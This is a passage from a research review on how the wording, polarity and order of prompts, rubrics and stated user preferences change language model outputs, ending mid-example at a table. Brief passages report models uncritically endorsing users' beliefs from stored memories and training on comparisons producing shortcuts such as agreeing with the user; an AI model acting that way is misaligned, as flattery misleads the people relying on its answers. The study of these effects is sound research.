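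Rewording a request can also make a model stop following the format the user asked for. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and ran them on five compact models at temperature zero. Some requests called for just a label or a single choice. After rewording, about 22 percent of the replies to these requests contained the correct label anywhere, and about 78 percent were prose that contained none of the permitted answers. The type of task predicted this failure better than the choice of model did.

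That would be a serious failure for someone who asked for "just the answer". How much of it is due to wording depends on how plainly each variant restated the format. The variants included expansions as well as close paraphrases, and a rewrite that keeps the question but softens "reply with one word" makes more responses acceptable.

Descriptions of a person raise a similar problem. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine formats for telling a model whom to imitate. Each format combines one of three ways of assigning the role ("You are…", "Think of…", or a short interview) with one of three ways of conveying identity (a plain description such as "a Hispanic woman", a form-like entry such as "a person of gender female", or a name such as "Ms. Garcia"). Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 demographic groups, and answered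 100 survey questions as members of eight of those groups.

Interviews and names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions, and to survey answers closer to those of real people in each group. The result for names partly reflects a difference in content, because "Ms. Garcia" only implies an ethnicity that "a Hispanic woman" states. The interview result is better evidence of a wording effect, since an interview can give the same facts as a description. If an assistant stores a summary of the user, the summary's format may affect its replies even when every fact in it is correct.

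Rewording has a milder effect with rubrics. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had GPT-4o mini score essays, summaries and other texts with an original rubric, a reworded one, and one with its criteria in reverse order. They report that agreement with human scores shifted more for methods that put the raw rubric straight into the prompt than for methods that process the scores afterwards. The methods differed less when the rubrics were short and simple. The study measured overall agreement, so it doesn't show how many individual essays got a different score.

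### Rewordings that change little

The study with 285 prompts suggests the opposite. Its prompts present a choice between a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged, such as a girl playing in shallow water and a camera lying in it. Models often help the girl first, and this tendency persisted under the rewordings that the two judges had approved.

A second experiment in that study compares wording with meaning more directly. Before choosing, models often wrote a rule in their reasoning, such as "human safety takes priority". The researchers kept the reasoning up to that point and then either neutralized the rule or paraphrased it. Neutralizing it lowered the share of choices in favour of the person or animal by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points in three Qwen models, while paraphrasing it produced no such drop. The rule came from the model rather than a user, but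 the design is good because both edits change the same sentence and only one removes its meaning.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store facts and preferences about a user. They measured how often the model uses a stored memory when answering an unrelated question, how often a memory leads it to endorse the user's beliefs uncritically, and how often it fails to use a memory that would help. They also paraphrased the user's question in a subset of 50 cases. The rate of irrelevant memory use fell from 36 to 34 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 70 to 64 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 68 to 76 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Rates of uncritical agreement hardly changed.

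They then tried three system prompts, modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and again found no consistent effect. Some individual results varied. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast failed to use a helpful memory in 2 percent of cases under one prompt and 12 percent under another. With 50 cases, a difference of ten percentage points is five cases, so the experiment can't distinguish a moderate effect from chance. Uncritical agreement also had little room to rise, because three of the five models already showed it in at least 96 percent of cases under every prompt.

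When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced a user's memories with someone else's, the rate of uncritical agreement fell from 59–100 percent, depending on the model, to 6–42 percent. The models' behaviour depended far more on what the memories contained than on how the question was phrased.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested how paraphrasing and other changes affect the choices one model, Llama 3.3 70B, makes between countries. Paraphrasing significantly altered the choices in 3 of 30 tests (10 percent), compared with 8 of 150 (5 percent) for changing the temperature and 22 of 60 (37 percent) for changing the setting, for instance from a news article to a video script.

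Since the threshold for significance was 5 percent, the temperature result is what chance alone would produce. The paraphrase result is not much stronger, because if the 30 tests were independent, chance would produce three or more significant results about one time in five. However, the researchers left out the roughly one-fifth of decisions that flipped when they swapped the order of the two countries. Those may be the decisions that rewording is most likely to change.

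These experiments reword questions, scoring instructions, descriptions of people, or the model's own reasoning, but none rewords a preference that a user has stated. *PersistBench* gives models stored preferences but doesn't change their wording. The closest test is still the one in *CURP*, which uses the reworded histories of 100 users.

### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't fully explain the mixed results, because Llama 3.3 70B's own results were mixed. When it acted as a judge, agreement between its verdicts across rewordings was only 0.34, but its choices between countries passed 27 of 30 stability tests.

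The task probably matters more. Suppose a model prefers one option and a rewording pushes it toward the other. Its choice changes only if the push is larger than the original preference. If a model strongly favours helping the girl before the camera, a rewording that would turn a 6 out of 10 into a 7 might not change its choice. Subasic and colleagues' results partly fit this account. Agreement was 0.69 when the judge decided whether evidence supported an answer, and 0.26 when it assessed a conversation's quality.

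The choice of statistic can make the same behaviour look stable or unstable. If a judge answers yes to 95 of 100 items under each of two wordings, but the five noes fall on different items each time, the raw agreement is 90 percent. Chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. *PersistBench* reports plain rates and Subasic and colleagues mostly report kappa, so their results may differ more than the models' behaviour did.

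Averages can also hide changes. In the judge experiments, wording changed the overall correlation with human ratings by at most 0.02, but individual verdicts often differed. *PersistBench* compares overall failure rates, so it could have missed changes that cancelled out. Such changes may not matter to a developer choosing between two models, but they matter to a user who is relying on a single answer.

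The strictness of the paraphrase check also varies. The rewrites in the girl-and-camera study had to pass two judges, whereas the judge prompts include pairs that arguably set different standards. Finally, the models differ in age. Most large effects come from small models or the GPT-4o generation, while several null results come from newer models such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models may be steadier. Subasic and colleagues suggest otherwise, based on a comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but that comparison measures how much the two models agree with each other, which doesn't show how either responds to rewording.

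### Settling the interpretation in advance

One remedy is to interpret the preference once and reuse the interpretation. In RULERS, a system by Hong and colleagues, a language model converts a rubric into a checklist with rules for what counts as evidence. The system then locks the checklist so that every text is judged against the same one. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites the evidence. A final step uses 200 human-scored examples to map the results onto the human scale.

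To measure what locking contributes, the researchers removed it and had the judge interpret the raw rubric afresh for each text. Agreement with human scores (1 is perfect) fell from 0.71 to 0.68 for essays, from 0.40 to 0.34 for summaries, from 0.53 to 0.51 for essays by learners of English, and from 0.61 to 0.55 for text generated from data. All four changes favour locking, but none is statistically conclusive. These figures also measure accuracy rather than stability under rewording. If two wordings of a rubric produce different checklists, locking preserves the difference.

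An assistant could do something similar by turning "I prefer short answers" into an explicit rule and showing it to the user for approval. The user could then correct a misreading once. But few users would supply 200 scored examples, so the assistant would have to skip the calibration step.

Another approach is to ask the same thing in several ways and combine the results. On three datasets, a single judge prompt's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.42 to 0.49, and the average over five wordings at 0.54 or 0.55. Counting only the cases where more than half of the wordings agreed raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but outside yes-or-no tasks, only 59 percent of cases had such a majority. Subasic and colleagues didn't compare this with asking the same prompt five times, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone. Using five wordings also takes five times as much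 compute, although a classifier that predicted when the extra wordings were necessary cut this to about twice as much.

If a program can check the preference, it is simpler to generate several answers and keep one that passes. Dong and colleagues found this the most effective remedy they tried. It made Qwen3-4B more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, which was otherwise the most reliable open model in their comparison. The method suits a preference like "under 100 words" better than one like "no padding", which no simple program can verify.

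### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to treat different wordings alike. *Position* (2026) argues for making self-consistency a goal of training. For paraphrases, this means the model should respond equivalently to a prompt and to any rewording that preserves its meaning. The simplest method is to add paraphrases to the training data, so that the model learns to behave the same way across many wordings.

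The clearest measured gain from training on varied wordings is in robots. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On one set of tasks where only the instruction reveals what the robot should do, rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 36.8 percentage points. After training on varied wordings, the drop was 4.0 points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. A control model given the same amount of extra training on only the original wordings still had a drop of 43.6 points. In another comparison, which used rewordings not seen in training, the drop shrank from 8.0 to 2.0 points, while the control's drop was 7.2.

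The control rules out extra practice as the explanation. The result is also relevant to MAESTRO, a method that trains a language model on sentences like "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Those sentences all have the same form, and the robots became dependent on one wording when they were trained that way. Rewording might hurt language models less, because they start with much more experience of paraphrase than robot controllers do.

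Evidence on text models is thinner. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that raised agreement across prompt variations by 14.6 percent, relative to a small model called T0-3B, on 8 of 11 datasets. Consistency also matters in reward models, because contradictory scores for one behaviour would mislead any model trained on them. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that score videos of robots against a written task. Averaging the scores across several paraphrases of the task helped only partly. Adding a term to the training objective that encourages equal scores for equivalent descriptions made the scores steadier and more accurate, without requiring extra queries when the model is in use.

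One risk of training for consistency is that a model can satisfy the objective perfectly by ignoring the text. The robotics researchers checked for this by giving their models the wrong instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would still have completed the original task. The models did so only 2.8 percent of the time after training, compared with 2.4 percent before, so the training had not made them ignore the instruction.

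Developers can build the same safeguard into the training data. Blair and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model to bring together pairs that share a stance but not vocabulary, and to push apart pairs that share vocabulary but not a stance. For the statement about religion and politics, the fine-tuned model correctly scored the faithful rewording above the reversed one, but only slightly (0.81 versus 0.79).

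## Asking for something or forbidding its opposite

A user can state a preference by asking for something ("I prefer short answers") or by ruling out its opposite ("Please don't give me long answers"). These statements differ in polarity. Survey researchers have known since 1941 that reversing a question's polarity doesn't simply reverse the answers.

### Forbid and allow

In a 1941 experiment, Donald Rugg asked one group of respondents whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. Anyone who would tolerate the speeches should say yes to allowing them and no to forbidding them. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh report in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (2013) that the share who said no to forbidding was 21 percentage points higher than the share who said yes to allowing.

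Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, attribute the gap to people who don't care either way. An indifferent person sees no need to forbid the speeches and no reason to endorse them, and so says no to both questions. If s is the share who support allowing the speeches and i is the share who are indifferent, then

yes to "allow" = s, and no to "forbid" = s + i,

which leaves a gap of i. Indifference alone would explain Rugg's result if 21 percent of the respondents were indifferent. Hippler and Schwarz found support for their account in four experiments with 1,008 German adults.

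Moderate opinions could have the same effect, because saying yes to either question sounds too strong to someone with a mild view. This explanation predicts the same percentages, with i now standing for the moderates, so we can't tell from the totals alone which one is right.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, examined whether questions using "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude. Two experiments, on the environment and on ethnic groups, indicated that they do. The verb changes which answer people choose to express their attitude, but not the attitude itself. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor", by contrast, seem to bring different things to mind. Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) reports ten more experiments, in which how extreme a yes sounds explained only part of the gap. Answers about allowing also have a less definite meaning,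 perhaps because allowing something can mean either lifting a ban or not imposing one.

Holleman's combined analysis of earlier experiments found a large average effect, but results varied so much that some new experiments would probably show the reverse. With other opposites, people are often more inclined to say yes instead. In a 1974 study, this happened with seven of twelve statements about consumer issues: respondents were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative version.

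Kamoen and colleagues tested how far such effects generalize by comparing 13 pairs of Dutch opposites in twelve split-ballot experiments, each with about 200 people. Participants read a text, such as a charity's magazine. Depending on their version of the questionnaire, they then rated, for example, how personal it was, how impersonal it was, or where it fell between the two. Students designed the experiments independently, so the texts, readers and rating scales all varied.

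Five of the 13 pairs showed an effect that held across experiments, and in all five, people judged the text more favourably when the question was negative. For example, people rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. Average ratings varied even more between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points, so a single new study could easily miss the effect. The pair "concise" and "wordy" was one of the eight with no general effect.

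### "Should" and "should not"

Some language models also answer no too often. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal to accept or reject. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The proposal was that he should rob the store in some prompts and that he should not in others.

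A model with a consistent view should agree with one proposal and disagree with the other, so its two rates of agreement should add up to about 100 percent. Averaged over the dilemmas, four small open models agreed with "should" 24 percent of the time and with "should not" 23 percent of the time, for a total of less than 50 percent. The eight American commercial models came much closer, with a total of 92 percent, while the four Chinese models agreed slightly too often, with a total of 116 percent. The American models could still be inconsistent on a single dilemma. In the robbery dilemma, they agreed 40 percent of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2 percent of the time that he should not.

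Rejecting both proposals can be coherent, because someone may think an action is permissible without being required. But people who coded 198 of the responses found only one that took this position. They also found that the forced yes-or-no answers exaggerated the models' support for the actions. Of 102 answers that seemed to support an action, 39 didn't, and in 25 of those the model's explanation opposed it. The models had to answer before explaining, which may account for some of the contradictions.

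Elkins and Chun warn that their audit measures a model's stance on what other people should do, not whether it obeys instructions. A model that rejects "He should not rob the store" might still obey a user who forbids something.

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested whether models answer yes-or-no questions consistently when a word is replaced with a synonym or an antonym. A synonym should not change the answer, but an antonym should reverse it, as when "Is the bridge open?" becomes "Is the bridge closed?" Many models were especially likely to answer inconsistently when the replacement was an antonym. Some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining, the stage before a model learns to act as an assistant, and later training didn't fully remove them.

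### What each wording allows

Polarity can also change what an instruction permits. Suppose a user wants an idea for dinner and has told the assistant either "Recommend vegetarian dishes" or "Don't recommend meat". A lentil curry satisfies both wordings and a beef stew satisfies neither. Grilled salmon isn't vegetarian, but it satisfies the ban for anyone who doesn't count fish as meat. A reply that recommends nothing, such as a question about the user's budget, also obeys the ban. In terms of acceptable outputs,

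A("Recommend vegetarian dishes", x) ⊂ A("Don't recommend meat", x),

so every reply that satisfies the request also satisfies the ban, but not the other way round.

Suppose a model always follows both the request for a vegetarian dish and the ban on meat, but suggests fish three times in ten when only meat is forbidden. A tester who counts vegetarian dishes will record 100 percent under the request and 70 percent under the ban. This 30-point polarity effect comes entirely from the difference in what the two wordings mean. To find real errors, the tester could score each reply against the wording the model received. The tester could also make the two wordings match in meaning, for example by comparing "Recommend one dish without meat or fish" with "Recommend one dish. Don't choose one with meat or fish."

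A model might also infer from "Don't recommend meat" that the user is a vegetarian, and leave out fish too. A vegetarian would welcome this, but someone who is only cutting down on meat would miss out on fish dishes they might like.

Some preferences are hard to state positively. For example, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues includes a user who avoids skincare products containing silicones, and a positive version of that preference would have to describe all the other skincare products.

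### One requirement in several wordings

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in meaning by choosing a requirement that a program can check exactly. They gave models 100 short tasks and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They worded the requirement in six ways and ran every combination three times. The table shows how often eleven models wrote the right number of words.

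| Wording (N is the required number) | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Negation alone can't explain these results, because the double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain request. A follow-up with nine models also varied the positive wording. "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The second wording contains no negative word, yet it beat the worst wording in the table by just 2.9 points.

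In all of these figures, every wording that contains "exactly N words" did better than every wording without it. Four more "avoid" and "exclude" wordings, none of which contains the phrase, scored between 18.7 and 36.9 percent. Models may have learned to follow this phrase because it appeared often in their training data. Zhan and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and a pattern found after the fact in about a dozen wordings could be a coincidence.

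All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, as the plain request does, but the models complied with it 12.2 percentage points less often.

The effect of positive or negative wording also depended on the requirement. When six models had to use a keyword exactly once, they succeeded 77.4 percent of the time with a positive wording, 55.3 percent with "do not" and 44.3 percent with "avoid". With "avoid", they usually failed by leaving the keyword out, as if the ban applied to the word itself. When the answer could be any length from 8 to 12 words, the three success rates were much closer, at 89.4, 85.8 and 80.6 percent. When the answer had to be in JSON, a strict format for structured data, the order reversed, with "avoid" succeeding most often, at 20.6 percent, and the positive wording least often, at 13.1 percent.

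This is the best available evidence on whether models follow requests better than prohibitions, and it shows that they don't always. The models tested were fairly recent and included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off. But users rarely want an exact word count, and far more replies would satisfy a request like "Please don't give me long answers."

### Naming the forbidden thing

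People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and language models may behave similarly. A prohibition usually has to name what it forbids, and naming it may make the model more likely to produce it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer. One prompt asks for the capital of France. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model gives the obvious answer when nothing forbids it. A second version of each prompt added an instruction not to use that word, and the model answered it 16 times. Rana fitted the results with the formula

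probability of using the forbidden word = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This gives about 5 percent when P₀ is near zero and 45 percent when P₀ is near one. The measured rates were similar, at 5 percent for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44 percent for those with P₀ of at least 0.8. The ban worked more often than not for the most obvious answers, but it was much less reliable for them than for unlikely ones.

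Rana compared the word's probability with and without the ban to see whether naming the word had backfired. Judged by the model's most likely answer to each prompt, the ban failed on 624 prompts and succeeded on 1,876. It raised the word's probability in 27 percent of the failures and 13 percent of the successes, or about one prompt in six overall. Naming the word can therefore backfire, but most failures have another cause. In another 40 percent of the failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably, but not by enough to keep the model from using the word.

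The model processes text through a series of 28 layers, and the forbidden word became likely only in the last six. In those layers, one type of component made the word more likely and another made it less likely. When the model used the word despite the ban, the first effect was stronger and the second weaker than when it obeyed. The model gave almost the same amount of attention to the forbidden word in the instruction in both cases, so attention to the word doesn't explain the failures.

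Rana then copied the model's internal state, one layer at a time, from a run without the ban into a run with it. Where the ban had worked, the copying raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. Where the ban had failed, the copying lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had made the word more likely in some of those prompts.

The task was unusually hard because the model had to give a one-word answer while avoiding the only correct word. Models cope better when they have other ways to reply. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Naming the forbidden words in the prompt helped one model, gpt-oss-20b, far more than it hurt. When the prompt didn't mention them, the model happened to avoid them in 24.7 percent of its descriptions. Listing them raised this to 72.2 percent,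 and switching on the model's reasoning raised it further.

Two studies point to a limited white bear effect, in which forbidding a concept leaves a trace of it in the model, but generally a weaker one than an ordinary mention does. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that an instruction not to mention something made it more accessible to the model immediately afterwards, and that this rebound grew when longer or related text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal state. Recovery was easiest after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress the concept, and much harder when the text never mentioned it.

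The model's tendency to do the forbidden thing may matter more than whether the instruction asks or forbids. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99 percent of programming constraints that matched what they usually do, but did 9.3 points worse on constraints that went against it. If the same holds for answer length, a ban on long answers should be hardest to enforce in a model that usually writes them. The researchers also suspect that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", though they didn't test matched pairs.

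### Asking for less of something

In an offline test reported in *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) added requests to the written taste profiles that Spotify generates for its listeners, then checked how the music recommendations changed. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of the top 20 tracks that fit the requested genre or mood from 56 to 74 percent on average. But "no electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music.

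The recommender in this test relied on an embedding model, whose vector mainly captured the topic, electronic music, and largely missed the "no". The same weakness led the embedding models that Blair and colleagues tested to place a reversed opinion closer to the original than they placed a faithful paraphrase. A chat model doesn't reduce a request to a single vector, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. But an assistant that searches for products or restaurants with an embedding model could interpret "no seafood" correctly and still retrieve a list of fish restaurants.

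Training can correct the fault. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes a film recommender that works from written summaries of users' tastes. The researchers changed phrases such as "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror" and measured how many films in that genre the system recommended. The number fell consistently only in a version trained on summaries that included both likes and dislikes.

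### Positive and negative principles

Developers face a similar choice when they write principles for training a model. In constitutional AI, one model follows written principles to choose between responses, and another model learns from those choices. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 such principles and had Llama 3 8B apply each one to 1,800 conversations. Each conversation came with two responses, and people who had never seen the principles had already chosen the one they preferred.

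The model's choices matched the human ones 57.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The odds of a match were 27 percent higher for positive principles, such as choosing the most helpful response, than for negative ones, such as choosing the least aggressive. Near that average, this is a difference of about six percentage points. Matches were also slightly more likely for principles about behaviour than for principles about character traits.

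Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained a model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and compared its responses with the original model's. Another copy of Llama 3 8B judged which response fitted each principle better. Negative principles seemed to work better here, making up eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best and only two of the ten on which it did worst.

Neither result isolates the effect of positive or negative wording, because the researchers compared different principles instead of rewording the same ones. Some of the negative principles that did well were concrete, such as caution about medical advice, while some of the positive ones that did badly were broad ideals, such as putting humanity first. The training conversations were also about avoiding harm, which could favour cautious principles however they were worded. The training had limited success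 overall, since the judge preferred the trained model's responses only 45.5 percent of the time across the 58 principles.

### The argument for prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that prohibitions are a more reliable basis for training than positive preferences. Human raters usually judge which of two responses is better. In Cheng's account, the answer depends on who wants the response and why, and on qualities that affect one another, such as detail and brevity. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture what people want, and that models trained on comparisons learn shortcuts such as agreeing with the user.

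On this view, prohibitions are discrete, because a response either breaks one or doesn't. They are also independent of one another and stable across contexts, and they can be checked without knowing the person's other preferences. Each new prohibition can only rule out responses, so after enough of them, almost everything left should be acceptable.

Cheng's examples, such as bans on malware and false statements, fit this description fairly well, but many prohibitions from users don't. "Don't give me long answers" has no sharp boundary, and what counts as long depends on the question. "Answer using exactly eight words" is a positive request, yet it is discrete and easy to check. These advantages come from being specific, and requests and prohibitions can both be specific.

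The step about removing responses has a similar weakness. If a user states both p and q, the acceptable outputs are those that satisfy both,

A(p and q, x) = A(p, x) ∩ A(q, x),

and this set can't be larger than A(p, x), whether q is a request or a ban. Nor does a shrinking set have to become a good one. A reply that recommends no dinner at all obeys every ban on particular foods, however many the user adds. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may resist negative description, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, accuracy and consistency.

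A rule can be easy to check but hard for a model to follow. In Zhan and colleagues' word-count tests, the same program checked responses to every wording, but compliance ranged from 18.7 to 54.9 percent across wordings. Rana's bans on single words were also easy to check, yet the model broke them as much as 44 percent of the time.

Cheng's best evidence is a study of mathematical reasoning in which a training method that only penalized wrong answers matched standard methods that also reward right ones. This result supports using negative examples to train a model, but it doesn't show that a trained model will respond better when a user words a preference as a ban.

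Checkable prohibitions are most useful after the model has produced an answer. When a forbidden word matters, Rana recommends checking the output with software, and a simple search can find the word. Prohibitions can also target a specific bad habit. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that the makers of six coding agents independently told their models not to make unrequested changes. In the dinner example, a filter could catch the beef stew, but the assistant would still need to know what the user likes to eat.

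## The order in which preferences are listed

People often state several preferences at once, and one has to come first. A user might ask an assistant to book "a cheap, direct flight" or "a direct, cheap flight". If the cheapest flight is direct, it satisfies both requests. If it has a stop, the order of the adjectives could affect which flight the model books, and it isn't obvious whether the order should matter.

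Researchers have studied the order of constraints in a prompt, criteria in a rubric, and questions and answer options in a survey. A model given a list of constraints produces one output that should satisfy them all. But a judge usually gives each rubric criterion its own score, and a survey respondent answers each question separately, so an earlier score or answer can affect a later one.

### Order effects in people

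Earlier questions can change what people have in mind when they reach later ones. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88 percent of Americans who had just been asked about George W. Bush's performance as president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78 percent of those who had not. Bush's rating hardly depended on which question came first.

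The order of answer options also affects which ones people choose. According to Pew Research Center, people who hear a list over the telephone tend to choose later options, while people who read it themselves tend to choose options near the top.

### Order effects in simulated respondents

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, from January 2026, a small language model answered questions from the World Values Survey as ten kinds of people. It leaned towards later options for every persona, whereas people reading a list tend to favour the top. The shift was about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, large compared with the effects in people, which the paper describes as generally modest.

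When the order of the options changed, the liberal persona's average fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The liberal and conservative personas differed by only 0.04 in the original order. Averaging over many questions may hide political differences that point in opposite directions, but the order of the options clearly had a large effect. Versions of the model fine-tuned on each group's own writing showed similar shifts, so the persona prompt probably wasn't the cause. The researchers suspect that the model's small size was.

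Question order can change a model's answers. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a 36-item questionnaire as each of 1,141 invented Korean personas. When the questions came in a fixed order, 33.4 percent of the personas who used streaming services said they watched short-form video. When each persona got the questions in a random order, 60.1 percent did. In the survey of real people, the figure was 69.8 percent.

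Kim and Cho also repeated the fixed order three times on the same day to measure how much the results varied by chance. Across the eight yes-or-no questions they compared, no result differed by more than 2.8 points between these runs, so chance can't explain a shift of almost 27 points. Three other questions also shifted by more than the reruns did. In the fixed order, the question on short videos came right after questions on streaming and YouTube, which may have lowered the answers. Kim and Cho didn't test that placement separately.

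### Several constraints in one prompt

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested how the order of constraints affects whether models follow them. They took 200 writing tasks and gave each one ten different sets of seven constraints, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. They arranged each set in 12 orders, which made 24,000 prompts, and used a program to check the responses.

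To rank the constraints by difficulty, the researchers measured how often a model followed each type across the whole dataset. For Llama 3 8B, length limits were the hardest and content requirements, such as adding a postscript, were the easiest. They then described each order with an index:

index = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier constraint first) / all pairs.

Seven constraints form 21 pairs. If the harder constraint comes first in 15 of them, the index is (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43. The index is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest.

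Most of the six models did best with the hardest constraints first. Llama 3 8B followed 53.3 percent of its constraints in the easy-to-hard order and 61.0 percent in the hard-to-easy order. Its score varied less, from 55.5 to 56.9 percent, across three sets of orders that shared the same index. It rarely satisfied all seven constraints in any order, though the share of responses that did rose from 2.0 percent in the easy-to-hard order to 3.5 percent in the hard-to-easy order.

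Much of the gain came from two types of hard constraint. Putting the hardest constraints first raised compliance with the required language from 28 to 67 percent and with the ban on commas from 23 to 53 percent. Compliance with length limits rose by less than three points, and compliance with content requirements fell from 81 to 75 percent.

The effect was larger when the user stated the task first and then added one constraint per message. In its final response, the same model followed 44.5 percent of constraints in the easy-to-hard order and 70.7 percent in the hard-to-easy order. Here the easy constraints gained most from coming last. The model met 87 percent of content requirements when they came late and 17 percent when they came early, perhaps because it dropped the early ones while making later revisions.

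Length limits showed the opposite pattern, scoring 62.6 percent when they came late and 44.1 percent when they came early. A text that meets its word limit can easily exceed it once the user asks for a title and three more sections. Someone who asks for brevity at the start of a long conversation may therefore benefit from repeating the request at the end.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies disagree about how much position matters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a constraint's position in a shuffled list explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in compliance. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models lists of up to 20 constraints for tasks such as writing a marketing email. The effect of position differed between models, and Claude,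 Gemini and Mixtral followed later items more often.

The two results may be compatible, because opposite effects in different models can cancel out when researchers pool them. Purpura and colleagues' measure may also understate the advantage of later items. It averages compliance at each position over every list that has that position, so the figure for position 20 comes only from lists of 20, while the figure for position 1 includes lists with a single item. If long lists are harder to follow, later positions will look worse than they are.

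### Criteria in a rubric

The evidence for an order effect is more consistent for rubrics. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria, such as coherence and surprise, and news summaries on four. Each model scored all the criteria from 1 to 5 in one reply, and the researchers rotated the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position.

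A criterion's score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests, one for each pairing of six judges with ten criteria. Chance alone would produce about three such results. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap for any criterion was 0.80 points. Moving a criterion by one place would usually matter less, since these figures compare only the best and worst positions.

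The prompt told the judges to evaluate the criteria "in this order" and to write one score per line, so a judge scoring the fourth criterion had its first three scores in the text it was reading. Those scores may have influenced later ones, as earlier answers can in a survey, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether they caused the shifts. When Hong and colleagues reversed a rubric's criteria in their test of RULERS, they reported overall agreement with human scores instead.

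Xu and colleagues also varied the order of the score descriptions for a single criterion, so the description of a 5 could come first or third. A judge with no position bias would choose each of the five positions 20 percent of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, choosing it 28 percent of the time. Because the favoured position depended on the model, no single rule about where to put an option would suit them all.

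The order of the score descriptions can also change which response ranks first. The researchers ranked four responses to each prompt, once with the usual order and once with scores averaged over ten orders. The top response changed for 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, since averaging can separate responses that received the same whole-number score under a single order.

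### The QQ equality

Researchers usually detect a question-order effect by comparing the answers to each question in the two orders. Under the QQ ("quantum question") equality, the share of people who answer yes to both or no to both of two yes-or-no questions should be the same in either order, even if the answers to each question shift.

Suppose an assistant's setup form asks whether the user wants short answers (A) and whether the user wants worked examples (B). One hundred people see A first and another hundred see B first, with these invented results:

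| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40 | 50 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 10 | 5 |
| No to A, yes to B | 20 | 25 |
| No to both | 30 | 20 |

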